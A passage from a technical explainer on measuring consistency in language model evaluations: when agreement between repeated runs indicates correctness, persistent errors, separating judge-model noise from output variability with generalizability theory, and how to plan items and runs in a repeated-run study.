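Every alteration in the study changed the question or the instructions about how to reason, so no repeats were identical. Identical repeats would probably agree even more often, which would put more of the errors in the consistent group.

The 60% figure doesn't carry over to other models and tasks. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing it token by token. Over 20 runs, these models gave stable wrong answers in 4.9% of cases, close to Zhang and colleagues' 5.2%. But such answers made up only 13.4% of the errors, because the models were wrong more than a third of the time. The definition of a stable answer was also stricter than Zhang and colleagues'.

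### When nearly every answer is consistent

A model that agrees with itself on almost everything gives a consistency test little to work with. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 outputs that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected for an assignment. They used three models from the now dated GPT-4.1 family, with 50 runs per question. Ding later ran a smaller test on Claude models, with ten runs on each of 48 questions. These are the error rates of the modal answers on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions:

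| Model | All questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 88%. In each model family, the most consistent model was not the most accurate, and its agreement was a weaker indicator of correctness than a smaller model's. Ding notes that some GPQA questions appear ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would inflate the number of consistent errors.

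Some of the agreement was in the letter chosen rather than the content of the answer. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common choice had the same content in every order for only 35% of them, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Repeating a question word for word can't reveal this problem, because the options stay in the same place. Shuffling the options is therefore an easy extra test, although Zhang and colleagues' results show that it misses many errors.

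Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, applied their test of ten identical repeats to MedQA, a set of five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam, as well as to MMLU-Redux. As before, an answer counts as consistent if the model gave it at least nine times. The models are all old by current standards, but they show how widely the value of agreement can vary:

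| Model and test | Temperature | Accuracy | Questions answered consistently | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, MMLU-Redux | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, MMLU-Redux | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU-Redux | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 81% |
| BioMistral 7B, MedQA | 0.7 | 32.9% | 34% | 20% |

At a higher temperature, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave consistent answers less often, but consistency was a better sign that an answer was correct. At a temperature of 0.3, an answer that is only modestly more likely than the alternatives can appear in nearly every run. At 1.0, only answers that are much more likely than the alternatives do, and these were more often right. A developer who lowers the temperature to make a model look more reliable therefore also makes its consistency a weaker sign of correctness.

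For Llama 3.3 70B, agreement between repeated answers was almost useless as a sign of correctness. The model gave consistent wrong answers to 18% of the questions, and its most common answer was wrong on only another 1%.

On MedQA, BioMistral's consistent answers were less accurate than its answers overall, and about as accurate as random guessing among five options. Consistent answers were also less accurate than average for several other weak models. The oldest, Llama 1 7B, answered about 250 questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3 and got none of them right. Random guessing would have got about 50 right, so the cause may not be a lack of medical knowledge but something else, such as unreadable outputs that all counted as the same answer. On MMLU-Redux, by contrast, consistent answers were more accurate than average for every model Pinhanez and colleagues tested.

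### Agents and hard tasks

Researchers can compare an agent's actions as well as its answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that require facts from more than one article. The agents could search for articles, read them and submit an answer. Each model attempted each question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs.

When an agent used at most two different sequences of actions over the ten runs, its accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model. When it used four or more, its accuracy was 41% to 65%. Much of this gap reflects difficulty, since hard questions cause both errors and detours. Mehta therefore sorted the questions by how often the four models got them right. On the 36 hardest questions, the link appeared to reverse for three of the four models, but the result depended on how a program compared the answers with the key. These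 are the gaps in accuracy between consistent and inconsistent behaviour on those questions, in percentage points:

| Model | Answer must contain the key, or the key the answer | Answer must share enough words with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −5.6 | +8.9 |
| GPT-5 | +8.9 | +16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.8 | +9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −4.2 | +11.5 |

The first rule marked "Pasek and Paul" as wrong because the key had "Pasek & Paul". About 30% of the apparent consistent errors on hard questions were correct answers that agents gave repeatedly and the rule rejected for this kind of mismatch. The reversal is therefore not a real finding about the agents. Each gap also rests on only 9 to 24 questions per group, so even its sign is uncertain. The other 70% of the apparent errors were real, though, so agents did often repeat a wrong answer to a hard question.

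Mehta also used the runs to compare voting with answering only when three runs agreed:

| Model | Single run | Vote of three | When all three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting helped very little. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions, such as a bad first search, which can commit an agent to a wrong answer in run after run. Requiring agreement raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but by only about one point for Gemini 3 Pro.

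To make these gains, the agents leave many questions unanswered. Out of 100 questions, a single run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives about 81 or 82 right answers and 18 or 19 wrong ones. Requiring three runs to agree leaves about 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The rule removes about 11 wrong answers and 27 right ones, and it costs three times as much. This may be worthwhile if a wrong answer does serious harm and a person can handle the unanswered questions, but not otherwise.

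Consistency can also fail to show which model is correct. In Riasat's study of gene selection, all three models repeated their own top-20 lists exactly, but only Gemini 3's list matched the statistical reference. Testing consistency across different wordings wouldn't have identified the best model either. When Riasat compared two wordings of a similar request, Claude Opus 4.5 returned the same genes both times, while Gemini 3's two lists had an overlap of only 0.08. The wordings differed in their emphasis on statistical significance and effect size, so some change may have been justified.

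In another of Riasat's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 returned 20 gene names per run that didn't appear in the table it had received. Simply comparing the output with the table would have caught this without an answer key, but comparing the runs with each other would not.

### Persistent errors

Whether a model's wrong answers vary depends partly on why it is wrong. A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time, while one that has learned a popular myth will tend to repeat it. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) separated these two kinds of "hallucination", the usual term for a false statement presented as fact. They tested 16 older open models, varying the prompt's wording or the order of its options or examples. They called an answer persistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice.

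Most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, were persistent. Errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, were much more random, although accuracy on the two tests was broadly similar. Models with the same accuracy on one test could also differ in consistency. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both scored about 35% on Med-HALT, but when the order of the options changed, Llama 2 changed its answer to 61% of the questions and Llama 3 to only 31%.

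A persistent error can do more harm than a random one. One question described a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options, and that inconsistency might have made a doctor suspicious. Llama 3 8B Instruct always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

Common methods for detecting hallucinations detect some errors, but they work worst where models repeat their mistakes. Ganesh and colleagues tested four methods on three sets of questions, and compared the average scores of different groups of answers across the 16 models. The scores differed significantly between persistent and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and question set, and between right and wrong answers in 6. None of those 6 was on TruthfulQA, where most errors were persistent. Ganesh and colleagues conclude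 that the methods detect consistency, not correctness, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied persistent errors under identical repeats. They took a model's greedy answer to a question and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They then measured how well several detectors separated errors from correct answers, using the AUROC. This is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the ranges over four models and two sets of questions:

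| Detector | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's failure follows almost directly from the definition. If 16 answers mean the same thing, a new set of samples will have little or no entropy, and a correct answer with some variation will look more suspicious. The other rows are more informative, because those detectors don't compare answers with each other and still did worse. The model's own probabilities and its judgement of its answer often reflect the same mistake as the answer.

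Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, though they made far fewer other errors. The study tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the largest of which are now old.

Misleading information in a question can also lead a model to a wrong answer without making its answers less consistent. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a test in which 38 models answered a graduate economics exam over five rounds. Adding a red herring to the problems lowered average accuracy from 55% to 44%. The score for stability between rounds barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87, so monitoring consistency alone would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

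### Whether a second model helps

Tan and colleagues found that asking a different model can work well when a model repeats its own mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Adding evidence from a second model's internal activity improved the trained classifier for every model they tested.

Other studies found much more overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Zhang and colleagues' two models shared 159 consistent errors. If each model made consistent errors at the usual rate on the questions they had in common,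 it made about 220, so roughly 70% of its consistent errors were shared.

The format of the questions may explain much of the difference. Tan and colleagues used open questions, which two models can get wrong in many different ways. Writers of multiple-choice exams include wrong options that look right. The measures also differ, since Tan and colleagues counted only identical errors that both models made consistently. Nobody seems to have compared the two formats using the same questions and models, so the explanation based on format remains a guess.

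### When agreement can be trusted

Agreement between runs is good evidence that an answer is correct when the model is usually right about the subject, its wrong answers can vary, and its runs disagree fairly often. It is poor evidence on trick questions and popular myths, and for models that give the same answer to nearly everything. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the temperature is low.

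Agreement between runs is a safe way to decide how many runs to do. In a simulation with the GPT-4.1 data, Ding stopped sampling as soon as the runs had reached a clear consensus. This took about 20 runs per question instead of 50, and the error rate stayed the same. Stopping early doesn't change the error rate as long as the early runs give the same answer as the full vote, even if that answer is wrong.

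To accept answers without checking them, a developer needs to know how often consistent answers are wrong on that particular task. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring this on a small labelled sample first. Suppose the shop picks 200 real customer questions at random, runs each five times, and has its staff look up the right answers:

| | Questions | Modal answer wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
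| All five runs agree | 170 | 10 | 6% |
| At least one run differs | 30 | 12 | 40% |

Agreement is useful here because the error rates for unanimous and split answers are far apart. But accepting every unanimous answer would still let through 10 of the 22 errors, and about 6% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With a sample of this size, the true error rate among accepted answers could plausibly be from 3% to 10%.

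The staff have to check the unanimous answers as well as the others, because checking only the questions where the runs disagree would never reveal the 10 errors that every run repeated. Even if the staff checked 100 unanimous answers and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. To be reasonably sure that it was below 1%, they would need to check about 300 and find no errors.

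## Separating the grader's variability from the outputs'

A person or model grading an essay or a reply to a customer may give the same output different scores on different occasions, unlike an automatic test, which scores it the same way every time. When a system's score changes between runs, the second output may be better or worse, or the grader may have scored it differently by chance. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations if they grade each output only once.

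### Grading each output several times

A nested design separates the two sources of variability. The system produces several outputs for each item, and the grader scores each output several times without seeing its earlier scores. Any difference among the scores for a single output must come from the grader.

Suppose the shop's system writes five replies to the same complaint, and a model grades each reply three times on a ten-point scale:

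| Reply | Grading 1 | Grading 2 | Grading 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 7.7 |

The three scores for one reply have a variance of 0.10 on average. The five means have a variance of 0.25, but part of that is still grader noise, because a mean of three gradings keeps a third of the noise variance of one. With K gradings per output:

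Variance of outputs = variance of means − grader variance / K = 0.25 − 0.10 / 3 ≈ 0.22

If the shop had graded each reply only once, it would have measured a variance of about 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.32 on average, overstating the variance between replies by almost half. With a much noisier grader, whose scores for one reply had a variance of 0.75, the replies' mean scores would have a variance of 0.25 even if all five replies were equally good.

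Five replies give only a rough estimate, so a real study would average over many items. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) warns against skipping the subtraction, because averaging always leaves some noise. Its rule of thumb is that uncorrected comparisons are fairly stable only when most of the averages are based on at least 20 to 30 responses.

The same split works for pass/fail verdicts. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, write q for the chance that the grader passes a particular output:

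Variance of verdicts = variance of q + average of q(1 − q)

If q is the probability that the grader passes a given output, the variance of q across outputs reflects real differences between them, and the average of q(1 − q) is grader noise. Suppose half of all verdicts are passes. The grader may always pass half of the outputs and always fail the rest, or it may pass every output with probability 0.5. The total variance is 0.25 in both cases, and the data would look the same with only one verdict per output.

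Yin and colleagues used this split to train models. A judge model checked 16 outputs per prompt against each line of a checklist, five times each. On medical questions, more than 40% of the checklist signals were unstable. The team left out the lines that seemed to reflect judge noise more than differences between outputs, which raised the trained models' average scores by three to four points.

Regrading the same output measures only the grader's variability. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a system that examines students about their programs. In one test that regraded 49 of these examinations, the ICC was 0.999. But a second examination would bring different questions and answers, so a student's result could change far more between examinations than between regradings.

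### How well judge models agree with themselves

An early study of judges' self-agreement is now mainly of historical interest. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three small models choose the best of five answers to a question, 100 times per question. They calculated McDonald's omega, which estimates how strongly the repetitions reflect one underlying judgement. If the errors are independent:

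ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ)

Here λ is the strength of the link between one repetition and the underlying judgement, and θ is that repetition's error variance. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. At zero it was exactly 1 because every repetition was identical. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty point out that setting the temperature to zero only hides the randomness.

The lower omega values are hard to interpret. The formula gives the reliability of all the repetitions combined, so with 100 equally good repetitions, an omega of 0.70 would mean a reliability of only about 0.02 for a single verdict, which is hard to believe. Omega is also meant for numerical scores, but these judges chose among five letters with no natural order.

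Later studies used simpler measures. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports results from three runs per judge. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.563. Self-agreement also depended on the criterion. Two judges were consistent when rating the coherence of summaries but very inconsistent when rating their fluency.

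A grader's noise can vary widely between questions, which an average doesn't show. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small and dated judges compared pairs of responses and changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average. The median rate per question was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had a rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 questions.

Grader noise matters most when someone uses the scores to pick a winner. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) covers eight attempts at converting each of 39 tables. A judge scored every attempt three times, and all three scores matched for 68.6% of them. Yet the top-scoring attempts were the same in all three rounds for only 16 tables. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that the uncertainty from regrading was small compared with the full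 range of scores but about as large as the gap between neighbouring models.

Clear grading instructions seem to help a great deal. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences between judges explained 0.2%. Increasing the reasoning effort of one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, roughly halved the spread of its repeated scores but hardly changed their average. As with the ICC, the 95.6% figure depends partly on how much the answers differed in quality.

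Reducing a judge's variability can also make its grades worse. Yin and colleagues found that greedy decoding made their judge more stable but lowered its agreement with human experts by more than 15% compared with high reasoning effort.

### Generalizability theory

Having the same judge regrade an output measures only the judge's random error. If a judge always scores a reply higher when it opens with an apology, the nested design counts the resulting score gap as a real difference between outputs. A different judge, or the same judge with differently worded grading instructions, might not show that preference.

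Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, deals with several such sources of error at once. The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, meaning what the scores should tell apart, such as texts or systems. Facets are conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as the judge, the wording or the run. The analysis then splits the total variance into variance components, one for each source and each combination of sources. A large judge component means that some judges are stricter than others, while a large text-by-judge component means that judges disagree about which texts are better.

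The theory has two main coefficients:

Generalizability coefficient = V / (V + R)

Dependability coefficient = V / (V + R + S)

V is the variance between the objects of measurement, R is the error that changes their order, and S is the error that shifts all their scores up or down together. The generalizability coefficient suits rankings, like the consistency form of the ICC, and the dependability coefficient suits decisions based on a pass mark, like the absolute-agreement form.

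Researchers estimate the components in a G-study by collecting scores under many combinations of conditions. In a D-study, they predict the coefficients for a new design by dividing each error component by the number of conditions the design would average over. Using two judges instead of one halves the text-by-judge component, but having one judge grade everything ten times leaves it unchanged.

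### A worked example with simulated data

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, November 2026) is a tutorial that works through both kinds of study with simulated data. The data represent 120 short texts in which learners of English ask a professor for more time, scored from 0 to 5. Three models grade each text under four wordings of the same instructions, five times per combination, which makes 7,200 scores. Kishore chose the variances, so the example can show which checks detect a known error, but not how large each source of error is in real models.

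| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Wordings (some stricter than others) | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Models (some stricter than others) | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Text by wording | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Text by model | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Wording by model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Text by wording by model | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Reruns and unexplained error | 0.108 | 6.7% |

Most studies would check only whether one model with one wording agrees with itself. It does, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94 over the five reruns. But a model's particular opinion of a text recurs in every rerun, so this check counts it as part of the signal:

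Agreement between reruns = (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / (1.367 + 0.108) = 0.93

If the researcher wants scores that would hold up with another suitable model or wording, those three interactions belong with the error:

Generalizability coefficient = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

The dependability coefficient is lower still, at 0.67, because it also counts differences in strictness. The D-study predicts what other designs would achieve:

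| Wordings | Models | Runs | Gradings per text | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Five reruns cost five times as much as one but raise the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, because they reduce only the last component in the table (0.108). Four gradings spread over two models and two wordings raise it much more.

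The coefficient also depends on how broad a claim the researcher makes. If the three models are the only graders anyone will ever use, they are a fixed facet, and their average is by definition what the scores measure. The coefficient for the largest design in the table then rises from 0.93 to 0.98 with the same data.

Three models are also very few for estimating how much models differ in strictness. The estimate is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.020 to 4.136.

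Kishore also built a bias toward longer texts into the models' scores, and neither the reliability nor the agreement checks detected it. The average score over all models and wordings correlated at 0.88 with the average of three human raters, and the models' scores were only 0.01 standard deviations higher on average. Yet for every ten or so extra words, the models' scores rose by about 0.23 points relative to the humans' scores. Because all the models had this bias, the analysis counted it as a difference between texts, which raised the reliability coefficient.

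### Sources of error in real ratings

In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) applied the theory to 120 texts by 30 learners of Chinese, graded by two human raters and seven now-dated models. Scores from a single model had a reliability coefficient of 0.65 on one email task, but only 0.29 when the result also had to hold for other email tasks. For a single human rater, the coefficient fell from 0.85 to 0.54. Both fell because some students did better on one task than another. If everyone does the same task, those differences look like differences in ability.

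The size of the judge effect varies greatly between studies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Gemini models, had four judges score each response three times. Differences between responses accounted for 67.2% of the variance in scores. Of the remaining third, 46% came from differences between repeated scores by the same judge and roughly half from differences between judges, so taking the majority of three verdicts from one judge would address only about half the noise.

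Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, separated the variance between repeated outputs from the variance between judges. Five models each answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, and all five models graded every output once on a ten-point scale. These are the estimated variances for two of them:

| Source of variance | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.634 | 0.393 |
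| Repeated outputs to one question | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| Strictness of judges | 0.339 | 0.427 |
| Residual | 0.564 | 0.830 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten outputs may have made different points and still earned equally good scores, so the estimate of zero doesn't mean they were identical. The residual combines regrading noise with judges' disagreements about particular questions and outputs. Separating the two would have required each judge to grade the same output more than once. Someone who graded each output once with a single judge could easily mistake this residual for unstable quality.

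The choice of judge also changed the ranking. Three different models came first depending on which of the five judges did the grading. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first in its own grading but came last in the average of all five.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls the combined error from all these choices "total evaluation error". In one test, three judges decided whether 141 responses to risky prompts were safe. The test varied the wording and the temperature, and repeated each judgement. Messing then estimated how much each source contributed to the variance of the overall average:

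| Source | Share of the variance of the mean |
|---|---|
| Judge panel | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item by judge | 16.7% |
| Wording by judge | 12.4% |
| Reruns | under 0.5% |

Ordinary standard errors count only the variation between items. In this test and another on political ideology, they were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was roughly two to three times as large as it appeared. Collecting more items can make the intervals more misleading, because they narrow around one judge's opinion. In simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses, 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches.

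The percentages depend on which three judges were used. The judge-related terms had a total share of 73% with all three judges, and this varied from 68% to 83% when Messing removed each judge in turn. The correction is appropriate only for claims that go beyond the judges and wordings tested. Messing's intervals are too wide for a claim about that particular panel.

### Why reruns still matter for consistency

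Messing's figure of under 0.5% describes the error in an average over many items. Averaging divides the rerun noise by the product of the numbers of items, wordings, judges and reruns, but divides the judge variance only by the number of judges. For a single item, rerun noise was one of the larger components of variance, so reruns can still be useful.

One run on each of 1,000 items is enough to estimate an average success rate to within about three percentage points. But it can't distinguish a system that fails on the same items every time from one that fails on different items each time, like the shop's Systems A and B. A study of consistency therefore has to measure the variation between runs, even if that variation has little effect on the average.

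Messing's safety test also reran only the judges, on saved responses, and Kishore's simulated reruns are repeated gradings of the same texts. Neither result shows how much a system's outputs vary. To measure that, a researcher has to generate new outputs and, if the grader is noisy, grade each one more than once.

### Finding a stable but biased grader

Repetition can't expose a grader that makes the same mistake every time. One way to check for this is to have people grade a sample of the same outputs. In the study of 12 models grading Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli found that human grades for 30 to 100 essays were enough to achieve most of the possible correction. In the worst case, the correction reduced the share of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. It adjusted for a model's general strictness, but not for its disagreements with people about particular essays.

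A fixed sample can also reveal changes in the judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions, and in every pair the two versions differed in strictness, by up to 133 points on the 1,000-point scale. A school that switched versions between two year groups could have mistaken such a difference for a fall in standards. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five changes.

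Known-answer items show the direction of a grader's errors. Zhu tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on constructed science answers and found that it accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. The overall error rate of 4.7% does not show this leniency. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might remove many of the errors.

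To test for a preference for length, a researcher can subtract the human score from the model's score for each text and fit a regression:

Model score − human score = a + b × length

If b is clearly above zero, the model rewards length more than people do. This test detected Kishore's simulated bias. The same method works for spelling, politeness or any other feature that might sway a grader. The test can give a false alarm if the model simply spreads its scores more widely than people do, because the difference between model and human scores will then rise with anything related to quality. Adding the human score as a predictor in the regression guards against this.

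Human grades are an imperfect standard too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive citation. One examiner gave it 1 point and two others gave it 7 and 8, while three judge models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All six identified the missing citation, but the marking rules did not specify how serious the omission was. A clearer rule might settle the disagreement in such a case, but grading the answer more times would not.

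Adding more judge models doesn't help if they share a bias. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with those of trained observers. Many of the ratings were also negatively correlated with how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year, and combining the models by voting made this worse.

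The measure of learning is noisy and covers a whole year, while each model read part of one lesson, so even a very good grader's grades would probably have been only weakly related to learning. Still, the models that agreed best with the human observers did not predict learning any better than the others. A sample of human grades can therefore show whether a model grades as people do, but not whether people are grading what matters.

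## Designing and reporting a repeated-run study

A shop deciding whether to let a chatbot answer customers unchecked needs to know how often the chatbot is right, whether it answers the same question correctly every time, and what it does when it is wrong. These questions need different numbers of items and runs, so the shop should decide what it wants to know before it runs the study.

### Before the first run

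The shop first writes down the decision and the result that would change it. For example, the chatbot goes live if it answers at least 90% of questions correctly in all five runs and never promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments on draft guidance in early 2026. One response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, argues that evaluators should make reliability an objective from the start, because accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. Many evaluators would set a target for accuracy alone.

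Next, the shop fixes the conditions that stay the same in every run, such as the system prompt, settings and model version, and chooses the items. A random sample of recent customer questions is better than a list of interesting ones, and it should exclude any that staff used to write the system prompt. More runs can't correct an unrepresentative sample. Ten versions of the question about returning a lamp are closer to one item than to ten, so the shop should keep one of them or treat the group as a single unit.

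The shop also writes down its quality criterion and its rule for when two outputs count as the same before anyone sees the study's outputs. In the earlier example, agreement between the same five outputs ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the rule, so someone who chose the rule afterwards could pick one that gave a figure they liked. The shop can test the rule and the criterion beforehand on practice outputs from questions outside the study.

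Studies also need a rule for missing outputs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, which reanalyses the results of 16 models on recent LeetCode problems, counted a reply without usable code as a failure. When all five of one model's requests for a problem returned nothing, it excluded that problem for all models. Counting missing outputs as failures and excluding them can both be reasonable, but choosing between them after seeing the scores invites bias.

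### More items or more runs

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the uncertainty of mean accuracy in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Take M items, drawn at random from a larger population, with N independent runs on each. An item's average score can differ from the population average for two reasons:

- The item may be easier or harder than most. This contributes B, the variance between items in their success probabilities.
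- Its runs may have gone unusually well or badly. A single run contributes W, the average variance within items, and averaging N runs reduces this to W/N.

The two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to B + W/N. Averaging over M independent items then divides the sum by M:

Variance of mean accuracy = (B + W / N) / M

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 long professional tasks gave a B of 0.143 and a W of 0.040. With those values:

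| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 1 | 87 | 0.046 |
| 87 | 5 | 435 | 0.042 |
| 87 | Unlimited | – | 0.041 |
| 174 | 1 | 174 | 0.032 |
| 435 | 1 | 435 | 0.021 |

Adding items is a more efficient way to estimate accuracy than repeating runs on each item. Running each item five times instead of once requires five times as many outputs and barely reduces the standard error, while doubling the number of items requires only twice as many outputs and reduces it by almost a third.

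In the LeetCode results, too, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. Repeats could help more in other settings, because these runs mostly used a temperature of 0.3 and about 80% of the problems were either always or never solved. Messing compared ways of allocating a fixed budget on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using a small pilot to decide the allocation.

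The calculation changes when items are expensive, for example because an expert has to work out each correct answer. The best number of runs per item is then:

N = √((W / B) × (cost of a new item / cost of one run))

With the values above, five runs per item are worthwhile if a new item costs about 90 times as much as a run.

Estimating consistency requires repeated runs, but two per item are enough to start separating B from W. If the shop asks each of 200 questions twice and the two answers match for 80% of the questions, the 95% interval for agreement is about 74% to 86%.

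A study doesn't have to repeat every item. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes running every task once and repeating a random subset. Suppose a benchmark has 880 tasks, the full plan is five runs of each, and the budget covers only 1,100 of those 4,400 runs. The evaluator runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, then uses the number of repeated tasks whose two results disagree to bound how far the estimate could be from the score on all 4,400 runs. In tests on recorded results, this method gave narrower intervals than picking 1,100 runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

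These intervals cover only the planned runs on those 880 tasks, so they don't estimate how well a model would do on new tasks. The evaluator must also choose which tasks to repeat before seeing any results. Repeating only the failures would distort the measured consistency, because it would miss lucky successes.

### Running and grading

Running every item once per round, in a new random order each time, is better than doing all five runs of one item before moving to the next. If the server changes halfway through a round, the change will affect a random set of items. The rounds should follow each other closely, or the study will measure reproducibility over time. Researchers should save every output with its time, settings and model version, and should not replace a run because its output looks bad.

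Outputs are best graded in shuffled order, with run numbers and system names removed. A grader who knows that an answer comes from the fifth run, or has just seen four similar ones, may score it differently. For the same reason, it is best to score quality first and compare the outputs with one another in a separate pass. Whether the grader is a person or a model, having it grade some outputs twice shows how much of the variation comes from the grader.

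### Why runs are not extra items

Five runs on each of 87 items produce 435 results, but these are not independent observations. For example, if the chatbot has the wrong guarantee period in its instructions, five wrong answers about the guarantee are evidence of one problem. With the variances above, the 435 runs estimate accuracy as precisely as single runs on about 106 items.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value of 0.073. Adding runs made the error worse, because the incorrect standard error kept shrinking while the number of tasks stayed at 20. In simulations based on the LeetCode data, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time.

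The simplest remedy is to average the runs on each item first:

Standard error = standard deviation of the item averages / √M

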